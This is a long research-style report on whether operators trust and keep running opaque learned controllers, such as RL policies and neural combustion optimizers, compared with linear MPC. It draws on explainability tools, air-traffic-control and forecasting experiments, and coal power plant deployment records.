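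Some policies choose their moves partly at random. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) distinguishes these stochastic policies, which draw each action from a probability distribution, from deterministic ones, which always return the same action for the same state. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated test problems for process control, describes policy networks that output the mean and standard deviation of this distribution for each move. The randomness helps during training, and developers can remove it on a running plant by using the mean.

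#### Where Yokogawa's FKDPP fits

Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) is closest to this last group. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed it in 2018 and presented it that year in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control*. Dynamic policy programming changes the policy gradually between rounds of learning, so that a few misleading trials do not overturn it. The kernel measures how similar states are, so the algorithm can judge an action in a new state by how it turned out in similar earlier states. "Factorial" means that the algorithm splits up the set of possible actions. Four valves with five positions each have 625 combinations, but if the algorithm can treat each valve separately, it has only 20 positions to consider.

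As a result, FKDPP needs few trials. Kanokogi, one of its inventors, writes that on a simulated vinyl acetate plant it learned to adjust four valves from nine sensors in about 30 trials. On a real air-conditioning system at Yokogawa's semiconductor plant, it needed about 20 iterations, all on one day while production was stopped.

Kanokogi says that the system had by then developed "a process model", which suggests a model that could forecast the plant's behavior. However, *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) reports in its abstract that a closely related algorithm learned a stable policy without any knowledge of the model. An algorithm of that type estimates how good each action is and does not need to predict how each temperature and flow will change. Yokogawa could display a forecast from a separate simulator, but FKDPP would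 not have used that forecast to choose its move.

FKDPP may still be easier to explain than a large policy network. With nine sensors and four valves to consider, an engineer can plot the policy's response to each sensor in turn. An exact kernel method also lets the engineer look up which earlier states most influenced a decision. The 2020 method replaces the kernel with a faster approximation, so its decisions probably couldn't be traced directly to earlier states.

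Yokogawa also relied on testing before the algorithm ran a real chemical plant. Yokogawa (2022) describes an experiment on a control training system in 2019 and another on a simulator of an entire plant in April 2020. Such tests can show that a policy behaves well in the situations they cover, even if no one can explain its moves.

### What explanation tools provide

*Maintenance and Adoption in AI Based APC*, which the US refiners' trade association AFPM wrote with Imubit, presents explainability as a way for existing plant staff to use AI. The available explainability tools answer rather different questions.

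#### Step responses and sensitivity tests

Linares and Spinner produce step-response curves from their neural model. The software takes a set of operating conditions from the plant's history and holds the MVs fixed until the predictions settle. It then raises one MV by one unit and plots the predicted CV. Repeating this under low, medium and high conditions gives several curves for each pair of variables, whereas a linear controller has only one. Engineers check that each curve moves in the right direction, that any change of direction has a physical cause, and that the predictions are accurate.

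For the column, such a family of curves would show that reflux has a gain of 0.2 at one feed rate and 0.05 at another. An engineer could solve the two equations again with the gains for the current feed rate and get close to the move that a search-based optimizer had made. This recovers much of what makes MPC easy to explain. It works less well for a policy network, because the curves describe how the plant responds to a move, and the policy may not choose the move that an engineer would calculate from them.

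BCOOLER's developers found out why such checks are necessary. Their early networks predicted energy use well but were useless for choosing settings, because the predictions hardly changed when the settings did. The old controller had used nearly the same settings all the time, so the networks could predict energy use from the weather and the cooling load alone.

Luo and colleagues then wrote what they call unit tests. One test took a moment when the chillers were set to 42°F, changed the setting by half a degree, and compared the predicted effect on energy with the effect experts expected. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They were willing to accept a larger prediction error for a better score. These tests give engineers good grounds for confidence before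 a model goes live, but they don't show an operator why a pump has just slowed down.

#### Attributions

A third type of tool divides responsibility for a move among the inputs. The best known is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It starts from a reference output, introduces the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and gives each input its average effect. For input *j*, out of a full set of inputs *F*, the SHAP value is

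φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*, and *f(S)* is the output when the software knows only the inputs in *S*. The values add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output.

One controller cuts compressor output by 10 units only when pressure is high and forecast demand is low. Another makes the same cut when either is true. When both are true, both controllers cut by 10. The input that comes second in the order gets all the credit for the first controller's cut, while the input that comes first gets it for the second controller's. Averaged over both orders, each input gets 5 for either controller, so the attributions are identical. But if forecast demand then recovers while pressure stays high, the first controller will reverse its cut and the second will not. An operator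 deciding whether to step in needs to know which will happen, and the attributions don't show it.

#### The compressed-air study

In December 2025, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to explain an industrial RL policy in these ways, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. They studied a tool factory's compressed-air system, which has two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kW. They recorded about two weeks of data at five-second intervals, built a simulation from it, and trained a policy network there by trial and error. They then tested the policy against demand recorded at the factory. On one representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller by keeping the average pressure lower, and it stayed under the 8-bar limit. The policy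 did not run the real compressors, and one day is too little to establish a typical saving.

The team fed the policy hand-made situations, with pressure fixed at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and forecast demand rising from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At lower pressures, the policy raised output as demand grew. The rise was smooth in a version with one compressor and came in jumps with three, much as a conventional scheduler starts machines one by one. The team also measured how strongly the policy's output responded to small changes in each input across 800 random states, and calculated SHAP values for 120 states.

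Both rankings put pressure first in every version. They differed in one of the three-compressor versions, where SHAP ranked one compressor's current level above the first demand forecast and the sensitivity measure ranked it below. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two methods measure different things, but an operator who wanted to know what had driven a move would get two answers.

Bezold and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the sum of all the compressor outputs, so the values can help to explain why total output rose, but not why one compressor started instead of another. The team was surprised that the fixed-speed compressor tended to contribute negatively when it was already off. They suggested a cause but advised caution about it. They also applied SHAP to a policy after only five rounds of training and got an equally tidy chart, with a compressor level ranked first. Only someone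 who already knew that pressure should come first could tell from the chart that the policy was poor.

The training objective is not enough to explain the policy's moves either. The formula in the paper penalizes energy use, pressure above a reference value and switching compressors too often, but not pressure below the reference. As written, it would reward leaving the compressors off. Something else in the training presumably made the policy keep the pressure up, and an engineer would need to know what it was.

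Bezold and colleagues show that specialists can use explanations to check whether a policy is physically plausible. They report no test with operators, so experiments are still needed to find out whether such explanations change what people do in a control room.

### How transparent linear MPC really is

The argument that opacity will lead to more switch-offs is weaker if, as King finds, large linear controllers are already hard to follow. One reason they are hard to follow is the number of limits. Each of the 40 MVs on the crude oil column mentioned earlier can be at its low limit, at its high limit or free, which allows about 12 billion billion combinations, without counting the CVs. Most will never occur, but the rule that connects a disturbance to a move changes whenever the combination changes. Linear controllers therefore also respond differently to what looks like the same problem.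 In the example with four gains, steam fell by 0.87 when reflux was free and by 0.6 when reflux reached its limit and the controller held the impurity.

A conventional economic optimizer's moves can be even harder to explain. Imubit says that real-time optimizers are prone to "flip" between solutions and that only a few experts have traditionally understood them. Imubit sells a competing product, but flipping is a familiar property of linear optimization. On King's propane and butane column, a small change in price could move the best reflux setting by 13 units with no change in the column. Imubit claims that its own controller's output is smooth and continuous. If that holds in practice, operators might find its moves less startling, even though engineers find them harder to derive.

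Learned controllers can be predictable too. A deterministic policy returns the same move for the same inputs, and an engineer can replay a logged moment and change one reading at a time. Those inputs have to include recent history, because Imubit's plant model reads the past hour or two and the compressed-air policy has a memory component. Linear MPC also uses history, because it corrects its predictions with past errors. The designs differ more in what an engineer can do when an operator asks why the controller changed a particular setting.

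| Controller | How an engineer could answer | Same readings, same move? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear MPC | Fix that setting, solve again, and compare predictions and limits | Yes, with the same limits and recent history |
| BCOOLER | Score the option of leaving the setting alone | Not always, because of random exploration and daily retraining |
| Imubit's controller | Simulate the alternative on the plant model | Yes, if the policy is deterministic and nobody has retrained it |
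| Policy with no prediction | Run both options on a separate simulator, if the site has one | Yes, on the same conditions |

Getting any of these answers takes an engineer, the right software and some time. An operator watching reflux fall at three in the morning has none of them and has to decide what to do from the screen and experience. Both kinds of controller may be equally hard to understand at that moment, which weakens the case that operators will switch off learned controllers much sooner than linear ones. The larger difference probably comes the next day. With linear MPC, an engineer can often identify the limit or faulty gain that caused the move, and the operator can use that explanation the next time it happens. With a policy network, the engineer may have only a chart of which inputs mattered, so the operator will know little more when the same move happens again.

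## Experiments on whether people reject automation they cannot follow

When a controller cuts reflux, an operator may object because the screen gives no reason for the move or because the operator would not have made it. The first problem is opacity and the second is unfamiliarity, and either can occur without the other. A policy network that cuts steam just when the operator would have is opaque but familiar, whereas BCOOLER's chiller setting of 47°F looked wrong but had a simple explanation.

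Practitioners who say that operators switch off automation they do not understand rarely separate the effect of not understanding its reasoning from the effect of the decision itself. Experimenters can separate them by keeping the decision the same and varying how much of the reasoning people see, or by keeping the display the same and varying the decision.

### The MPC operator's screen

Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, used cognitive task analysis to study what MPC operators have to notice, work out and decide. They concluded that the displays of the time, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not properly support operators in monitoring, diagnosing or controlling the MPC. Their replacement, the Elucidator, makes relationships in the data easier to see and arranges the screens around the operator's tasks.

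*The MPC elucidator* argues that good interface design can make advanced automation much simpler to operate and easier to understand. Its abstract does not report whether operators then left the controller on for longer. The paper is therefore good evidence that some of MPC's opacity came from its screens, but not that better screens reduce switch-offs. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, citing Jamieson and Guerlain (2000), says that it is essential for operators to understand MPC's control loops and that this is mentally demanding. An RL optimizer with a well-designed display could be easier to follow than a linear controller that shows operators pages of numbers.

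### Advice in a person's own style

The best experiment on unfamiliarity comes from air traffic control. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a simulation in which 16 experienced controllers first resolved conflicts by hand (a conflict is a pair of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other). Two weeks later, they worked through disguised versions of the same conflicts with advice they believed was automated. Half the advice was actually the controller's own earlier solution, and half was a colleague's different but safe solution. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice.

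Participants accepted 75.0% of their own solutions (192 of 256) and 56.6% of their colleagues' (145 of 256), a significant difference (p = 0.005). They responded to their own solutions in 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for their colleagues'. The display was the same throughout and gave no reason for the advice, so the 18-percentage-point difference in acceptance reflects unfamiliarity rather than a difference in opacity.

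Participants still rejected a quarter of their own solutions. Westin suggests that people may be inconsistent over time. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) reports a follow-up with 14 Swedish air traffic controllers that offers some support. Ten of the 14 solved the same conflict the same way on all four attempts, by at least one way of classifying solutions, but they did not agree on the best solution. An optimizer that copied one operator perfectly would still meet some resistance from that operator, and probably more from operators on other shifts.

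Engineers can at least avoid needless differences between how the controller and the operators run the plant. Boder suggests that a controller may need some of the operators' know-how built in, such as the order in which they make moves or give up constraints. This is easier in MPC than in reinforcement learning, because an engineer can edit the priorities without retraining the controller.

Workload mattered about as much as familiarity in Westin's experiment. Participants accepted 74.6% of advice in busy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, perhaps because they had less time to evaluate it when traffic was busy. This does not mean that busy plant operators will leave an optimizer on. Accepting the advice was the quickest way to deal with a conflict in the simulation, but an operator may find it quicker to turn off a puzzling controller.

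The experiment also compared two levels of authority that resemble advisory mode and closed loop. Under one, the software acted only if the participant agreed, and under the other, it acted unless the participant objected. Westin found no difference between them. But participants nearly always answered before the 15 seconds ran out, so they rarely saw what the software did without an answer, which is where the two levels differed.

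Later results are weaker. In the follow-up, nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference that could easily be chance. Five experienced air traffic controllers accepted 19 out of 20 whatever the style, and two participants agreed with a statement that they had accepted advice "even though I did not agree". The main finding therefore rests largely on 16 people, and participants in a simulator can accept advice they disagree with.

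### Advice from a learned controller

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues replaced the replays with machine learning. They tested 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and had usable data from 32. Each participant received advice from three sources: a model of that person's own style, a model of the group's style, and an RL agent that ignored both and tried to avoid conflicts with as little detour as possible. The RL agent tuned an existing formula for keeping aircraft apart, mainly by choosing how far apart they should pass and how early to act. This made it easier to explain than a policy network that chooses every move itself.

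Participants could change the advice before carrying it out. The table gives the average difference, in nautical miles, between the separation the software advised and the one the participant produced, for one of the two traffic scenarios.

| Site | Personal advice | Group advice | RL advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

Of the three kinds of advice, Italian participants changed the RL advice least and Swedish participants changed it most, although the pairwise differences in Sweden were not statistically significant. Participants in the Italian scenario also reported agreeing more with the RL advice than with the advice meant to copy them (p = 0.028), but those in the second Swedish scenario agreed with it much less than with the other two kinds (p < 0.001).

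The RL agent had different options at the two sites and learned different strategies. In Italy, it acted early, turned an aircraft by about 15 degrees and aimed for a separation of about 7 miles. In Sweden, it acted later than most participants would have and aimed for about 10.5 miles. The personal models were also rough, because the team had only six examples of each person's solutions to a given conflict. As a result, participants in the Italian scenario found the RL advice closer to their own practice than the "personal" advice.

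In the three scenarios with clear differences in agreement, participants agreed most with the advice they also rated as most like their own. They gave both ratings at the same time, so approval may have influenced the similarity rating. Even so, the pattern suggests that people respond more to what a controller does than to how it learned. An RL optimizer whose moves resemble good operating practice may meet less resistance than a linear controller whose moves do not.

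### When an explanation makes things worse

The same experiment varied how much the software explained its advice. At the lowest level, participants saw only the advised heading. The next level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close to another. The highest level also stated in words what the software was aiming for, including the separation distance. The team expected acceptance to rise with each level but found no overall effect. If anything, acceptance fell slightly as explanation increased.

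Participants' own preferences help to explain this. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, participants who usually kept aircraft about as far apart as the RL agent did changed its target by a median of zero miles, while those with different habits changed it by a median of 2.57 miles (p < 0.001). Once the software showed its target, people could see where they disagreed with it. Explaining an unfamiliar move can therefore lead to more overrides, some of which may be justified.

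The nine trainees in the earlier follow-up also compared two displays, one of which showed more of the constraints around each aircraft. They said that display made the reasons for a solution easier to understand, but they accepted the same share of advice with both.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of opacity more cleanly by giving people the same predictions whether or not they could see how the model made them. In the first experiment, 1,250 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear model that used either two or eight features of each apartment, such as its floor area. Some of them could see the model's coefficients, and the others saw only its prediction.

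People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed it no more closely than other participants followed their own models, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients were less likely than the others to correct these errors.

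Three further experiments brought the total to 3,800 participants. The results held when the team scaled the prices down to typical American levels. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those with visible coefficients became better at correcting its mistakes. In the last experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients. The team thinks the extra detail had distracted people from noticing that the apartments were unusual.

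So explanations can increase reliance on a model when it is wrong without increasing it when it is right. The air traffic results look like the opposite, since more explanation led some people to intervene more. This may be because the explanations were different. An air traffic controller can compare a target separation, which is one number, with long-standing habit, whereas eight coefficients take effort to absorb and most people have nothing to compare them with.

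If this carries over to plants, showing operators a predicted impurity or a limit the controller is approaching should help them more than a SHAP chart of which inputs mattered. A warning that the plant has moved outside the conditions in the training data might help most, because it would serve the same purpose as the note about the unusual apartments.

### Different remedies for opacity and unfamiliarity

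An operator who would accept a move if the reason were clear needs a better display or an engineer who can reconstruct the move. Explanation doesn't help an operator who understands the reason and still thinks the move is wrong. That operator needs evidence from a simulator or supervised trial that the move works, or a controller that starts closer to existing practice.

In their follow-up, Westin and colleagues note that people may not trust a new system until they have used it, and may not use it until they trust it. They hypothesize that software should first imitate its user and depart from the user's habits only as trust grows. An RL optimizer could do this by starting with narrow limits around the settings operators normally use. The delay would cost money, as the tight reflux limit on King's column did, and a plant that never widened the limits would have paid a lot for an optimizer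 that only imitated its operators.

If the operators' habit is wrong, a controller that copies it will win acceptance without improving anything. Westin warns that matching a person's style can raise trust regardless of how well the system performs.

### Seeing mistakes and being able to adjust

People also judge automation by its errors. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that most participants who knew nothing of a statistical algorithm's record chose to rely on it, but those who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to choose a human forecaster, even if they had watched the algorithm do better. Distrust of algorithms is therefore not a fixed attitude, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, conclude that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment.

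Operators see a plant controller perform on every shift, so they are more like the participants who had seen the automation make errors. An operator who can't tell an opaque controller's clever moves from its bad ones may count both as mistakes, and so think it makes more mistakes than it does.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). In the first study, they asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked on a mathematics test, on a scale from 0 to 100, and paid them up to $5 for accuracy. Participants had access to a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 points on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using them. A second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20. A fourth saw the forecasts and could use them as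 they liked.

Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could adjust it, and they forecast better as a result. In a second study, how much they could adjust it made little difference to their choice. In a third, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied, thought better of it and were more willing to use it again. Tightly restricting the adjustments also led to better forecasts in the long run.

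Plant operators who can only turn a controller on or off, as at a few of the sites Boder describes, are in the same position as the participants who had to use the model unchanged or not at all. Operators might therefore keep an RL optimizer on for longer if they could shift its targets by a small, fixed amount. Letting them change its limits freely could have the same effect, but they could end up clamping the optimizer, which means narrowing the limits until it has little room to act.

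### What laboratory tasks leave out

None of these experiments put plant operators in charge of a learned controller, and their percentages do not translate into switch-off rates. An optimizer that moves every five minutes makes 288 moves a day. If operators accepted 99.9% of those moves and switched the optimizer off whenever they rejected one, they would switch it off about twice a week. If they rejected 25% or 43% of moves, the rates in Westin's experiment, closed-loop control would be impossible.

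In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question more generally whether existing data on human performance are suitable for design decisions in complex workplaces. Jamieson also worked on the MPC Elucidator, so he knows both process control and the laboratory literature.

The experiments were too short to show how operators' reactions change over months. Westin's scenarios lasted about two minutes each, and the test-score study took 20 minutes. With months of use, a move that seemed strange in the first week may become familiar, which would reduce switch-offs, but operators will also see more errors, which would make switch-offs more likely. Westin expects matching a person's style to matter most when a system is new, so the results are probably a better guide to an optimizer's first weeks than to its third year.

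Participants also decided alone, whereas a control-room operator takes over from a colleague who may have left the optimizer off and passed on an opinion of it. One error during a night shift could then affect how four or five crews use the optimizer, including operators who never saw the error. A controller that adapted to each operator's style would also complicate handover, because the incoming operator would have to understand settings that suited someone else.

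The stakes were also low, since a poor estimate cost a participant at most part of a small bonus, whereas a poor move on a column can spoil a tank of product or bring the unit close to a trip. Fear of these outcomes might make operators quicker to take over, but it might just as easily make them slower, because an operator who switches off a working optimizer will have to explain why if the unit then trips.

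## Neural-network optimizers in power stations

Since the 1990s, operators of coal-fired power stations have worked with neural networks that adjust the boiler in closed loop and that they are free to turn off. This experience is the closest precedent for an RL optimizer, and it lasted for years, unlike the laboratory tasks. EPRI's *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005), a survey from the US electricity industry's research institute, reports that more than 400 American generating units, 280–300 of them coal-fired, had used optimization software. Some products used other methods, but the specialist suppliers that dominated the market mostly relied on neural networks.

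### What the optimizers adjusted

A boiler's ordinary controls set the total flow of coal and air according to how much power the unit has to produce. The designer's curves give an approximate setting for each feeder and air damper, but operators have some freedom in how they spread the coal and air around the furnace. They adjust this with biases, which are offsets added to the normal settings. If the curve puts a damper at 40% open, a bias of +2 opens it to 42%.

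The main aim was to produce less nitrogen oxide (NOx), a pollutant that forms in the flame. How much forms depends on temperature and oxygen. According to EPRI, the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required plants to cut NOx but left them some choice of method, and software could save them the cost of new burners. Deregulation also pushed utilities to get more power from each tonne of coal. Some optimizers also directed the soot blowers, which use jets of steam to clean ash off the boiler tubes. Ash blocks heat if it is left too long, but cleaning too often wastes steam and wears out the tubes.

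*Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex* (James, McDermott and colleagues, 2008) describes how one such product, NeuCo's CombustionOpt, works. Operators mostly set the biases and left them alone for the rest of the shift, whereas CombustionOpt typically moves 25 to 50 of them in small steps every few minutes. Its neural networks predict how a change would affect NOx and efficiency, and an optimizer searches those predictions for better settings. The design is therefore closer to BCOOLER than to a policy network.

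CombustionOpt can also experiment without a model. It moves one rarely used bias, and if NOx does not improve, it moves that bias the other way. Once it has tested every bias, it moves them all together in the directions that helped. These trials also provide training data for the networks.

### The Baldwin Energy Complex

The best-documented case is Baldwin, a three-unit coal plant in Illinois that belonged to Dynegy. NeuCo developed and installed its optimizers there between 2004 and 2007, at a cost of about $19 million. The US Department of Energy paid 45%, which NeuCo was to repay from later sales. NeuCo also wrote the final report, so it was assessing software it had to sell.

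Operators had a master switch for each optimizer on their control screens. They could also enable or disable each CombustionOpt bias separately, but SootOpt, the soot-blowing optimizer, was either fully on or fully off. James and colleagues chart the state of the master switches over 1,450 days, and the share of available biases that operators had enabled. Few published records show operators disabling individual variables as well as switching an optimizer off completely.

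| Optimizer | Time switched on | Share of biases enabled | Reasons for delays and gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CombustionOpt, Unit 1 | Increasingly consistent | Generally rose | Trouble understanding the boiler in 2005 |
| CombustionOpt, Unit 2 | Increasingly consistent | Generally rose | The same, after a slightly later start |
| CombustionOpt, Unit 3 | Increasingly consistent | Charted, with no trend stated | Installation waited for an outage; retuning in late 2006 |
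| SootOpt, Unit 3 | Intermittent at first, later up and down | Does not apply | Work to coordinate it with CombustionOpt; faulty instruments |

James and colleagues give no percentages for any unit, so Baldwin cannot be compared with the averages of 77% and 86% for linear controllers. The trend is still informative, because operators used these optimizers more over time, whereas use of neglected linear controllers usually declines. But Baldwin was a demonstration project with the vendor closely involved throughout, and the record stops soon after the project ended. The reasons given for the gaps are all technical and cover long interruptions, so they don't explain why an operator turned CombustionOpt off on a particular night.

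NeuCo connected more than 50 biases on each of Units 1 and 2, but the plant asked it to start with the most important problems and to limit the risk to units that ran nearly all the time. Biases that stayed off may therefore reflect a cautious plan more than operators' distrust.

#### The trouble in 2005

Units 1 and 2 are cyclone boilers, which burn coal in barrel-shaped chambers where the ash melts and runs out as slag. Baldwin had switched to a coal whose ash flows well only within a narrow range of temperatures. Reducing the air lowers NOx but can upset the flow of slag. If the slag hardens and fills a cyclone, the plant may have to shut down the unit and clear the cyclone with dynamite. No reliable instrument measured conditions inside the cyclones, so an experienced engineer looked through a sight glass twice a day and judged them by the colour of the flame.

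CombustionOpt first modelled NOx and ammonia. In December 2005, the team shifted its focus to keeping the cyclones stable and added expert rules for when slag flow began to deteriorate. The team later used the signal from the flame scanners, which normally only detect whether a flame is present, as a rough guide to temperature. CombustionOpt then tried to keep this signal above 65% while it cut the air.

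Boder would recognize this as a missing constraint, because the early optimizer did not directly protect what the plant's staff had most reason to worry about. A better neural model of NOx would not have fixed that. Operators left the optimizer on more consistently in later years, although the change of strategy was only one of several improvements.

#### What the optimizers achieved

James and colleagues report that NOx fell by 12–14%, well above the 5% target. Fuel efficiency improved by about 0.7%, less than half of NeuCo's target. They compared roughly a year of data from 2005–06, when the optimizers were off, with a year from 2007, when they were on, and counted only periods of high load.

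Average measured NOx at the stack fell by about 1% on Unit 1, 6% on Unit 2 and 5% on Unit 3, much less than 12%. This is partly because Units 1 and 2 have catalytic reactors that destroy NOx with ammonia. A control loop adds enough ammonia to hold stack NOx at the operator's setpoint, so when the furnace produces less NOx, the result is mostly lower ammonia use. Ammonia use fell by 27% on Unit 1 and 9% on Unit 2. Much of the 12% reduction therefore appears to come from Unit 1.

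The comparison also leaves out the hours in 2007 when the optimizers were off. An optimizer that cuts NOx by 12% when running, but runs only three-quarters of the time, lowers the plant's average by 9%.

### Other figures for time in use

The highest figure for time in control comes from Kightlinger's *Why Neural Networks Are No-Brainers for Power Plants*, an undated article on the website of GE, which supplies power-plant equipment and software. In a 45-day test on two 730 MW coal units, NeuCo's optimizer was in control 95% of the time, and people ran the boilers for the other 54 hours or so. NOx fell by 10%. The plant had an unusually strong reason to leave the optimizer on, because the state regulator planned to restrict its output if it missed its NOx limit. Forty-five days is also too short for most of the organizational problems that shut controllers down to develop.

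*Sustainable NOx emission reduction at a coal-fired power station* (Tuttle, Vesel and colleagues, 2019) reports on two years of closed-loop operation of a neural optimizer at a 490 MW unit. The software searched its neural model with a particle swarm, a method in which many candidate settings shift step by step towards the best ones found so far. NOx fell by 22.5%, and the final service factor was 86%. A later conference paper, *Long-Term Hybrid AI-Expert Combustion Optimization System* (Tuttle, Vesel and colleagues, 2020), adds that the optimizer had more than 80 manipulated variables and attributes the service factor to high operator acceptance.

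That 86% equals the average that Shell reported for linear APC, but it comes from one unit, while Shell's figure comes from a company-wide survey. Two of the paper's five authors also worked for Griffin Open Systems, which supplied the software, and operators may have dropped or clamped some of the 80 variables. Still, operators at this plant evidently left a neural optimizer on for about as much of the time as operators elsewhere left a linear one on.

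The optimizer at the 490 MW unit combined a neural network with expert rules based on the plant's best operating practices. The number of times the boiler exceeded its high-temperature limits fell by 87%. Operators may have kept the optimizer on partly because it handled a problem they would otherwise have had to deal with themselves. If so, its acceptance is weak evidence of how they would treat a neural network on its own.

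Tuttle and colleagues describe the practical record of neural combustion optimizers as "mixed success", because models get worse over time and are hard to customize. They do not present their own result as typical. They also note that earlier publications covered only offline studies and short tests, so the published successes provide little evidence of what happened afterwards.

Pegasus, NeuCo's main rival, claimed wide use of its NeuSIGHT optimizer. An article from around 2000 in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems says that more than 25 sites had it, most of them in closed loop, but does not give the hours it was in use. At the Labadie station in Missouri, according to the article, operators could bypass NeuSIGHT completely when the boiler was upset, or remove single groups of variables from its control and leave the rest. The article says the second option helped operators accept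 the software, which fits the experiments in which people were more willing to use a model they could adjust.

### How many stayed in use

EPRI is the best source on what happened next because it asked the utilities. Its consultant contacted 15 of them, which together had optimizers on about 100 units, and used their answers to estimate nationwide use. By that estimate, 100–130 of the 280–300 coal units with optimization software (35–45%) were still using it in 2005, all in closed loop.

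The average hides large differences between products.

| Product | Reported installations | Still in use in 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ultramax (not neural) | About 65 | None |
| GNOCIS | About 20 | 1 |
| Pavilion | Not given | About half |
| NeuCo and Pegasus | More than 100 and about 70 | 50–70% |

Ultramax worked only in advisory mode, and its use ended when plant engineers stopped consulting it and the company that supplied it ceased to exist. This dependence on engineers' daily attention may be one reason why only closed-loop systems survived, although losing the supplier would have hurt Ultramax in either mode. If all Ultramax installations were on coal units, between 43% and 60% of the remaining units were still using an optimizer.

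The share of coal units that had abandoned optimization, 55–65%, is close to the 65% that Shook gives, without a source, for linear APC after about three years, but some of the coal units had installed their software a decade earlier. These figures are too rough to show that neural optimizers lasted longer, and they don't support the prediction that operators will drop neural optimizers much sooner.

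Power stations continued to use neural optimizers after 2005. The 490 MW study began long after the survey, and Turbomachinery Magazine (2024) describes optimizers on two of the three coal units at the Jeffrey Energy Center. *Operational Hybrid Neural Network Model for NO Forecast and Control* (Chu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports a neural model that controls ammonia injection on a working 1 GW unit. None of these sources gives a newer survival rate for the optimizers.

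The number of installations has become a less reliable guide to use, because US rules now reward owners for having the software. According to Power Magazine, the federal standards for mercury and other toxic emissions normally require plants to report boiler tune-ups every three years, but units that use neural-network optimization can report every four. An owner could value that extra year even if the operators rarely ran the optimizer.

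### Whether opacity or model decay ended their use

EPRI lists reasons why plants shut optimizers down but does not count how often each applied. Plants had bought many of the early systems to avoid installing new NOx equipment, and these systems lost their purpose when later regulations required the equipment anyway. EPRI adds that plants often stopped using an optimizer without being dissatisfied with it.

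The new equipment also changed the boiler, so the neural models no longer matched it. Plants needed paid help from the supplier to recalibrate the software, although some suppliers had claimed that a plant engineer could do it by changing a few parameters. Some utilities chose to shut the optimizer down instead. This dependence on the supplier is a stronger version of the repair problem with policy networks. A temporary switch-off can become permanent when site engineers cannot fix the model themselves.

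Slower changes seem to have caused less trouble where the software retrained itself. James and colleagues compare two neural models of NOx that started out equally accurate. Over seven days, the one the software retuned every night predicted NOx better than the one it had stopped retuning. They write that a model can become obsolete within weeks without recalibration. NeuCo had an interest in saying so, since automatic retraining was one of its selling points. But if the claim is even roughly right, these models went out of date much faster than linear MPC models, which by most accounts remain useful for two or three years.

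Nightly retraining can adapt a model to gradual boiler fouling or slightly different coal, but it cannot by itself add the variables and objectives that come with a new catalytic reactor. Model decay therefore helped end the use of neural optimizers, mostly when a plant changed enough to need outside help and nobody would pay for it.

EPRI's estimates are modest: $400,000 for a typical first installation, $20,000–40,000 a year for a support contract, and 10–20% of one engineer's time for upkeep. Finding that time seems to have mattered a great deal. At the Kingston plant in Tennessee, staff completed a successful project on one unit, then stopped using the optimizer when the engineer who championed it moved to another plant. At Labadie, which had three engineers working on plant performance, Pegasus software had been running for more than four years. The utility Cinergy installed Pegasus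 software on nearly all of its larger units, but operators turned it off on a number of them. The boilers at Labadie and Cinergy also differed, but the opacity of neural networks can't easily explain the contrast, because both used the same supplier's networks.

Some operators in the survey did not understand why the optimizer had to change settings so often. They disliked the changes, especially during calibration, when the software deliberately varies the settings to learn how the boiler responds, so some changes had no immediate benefit. An RL optimizer that learns on a simulator can avoid most of these experimental changes, but one that continues to explore on the plant, as BCOOLER did, will provoke the same complaint.

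EPRI also found that the more an engineer knew about how power plants work, the harder it was to accept these changes. These engineers had firm views about how to run the boiler, and the optimizer's behaviour conflicted with those views. That conflict is closer to the unfamiliarity that Westin measured among air traffic controllers than to opacity. Other operators believed that a smart operator could do as well as the software, or that they would lose their jobs because of it, and both objections apply to linear models as well as neural ones.

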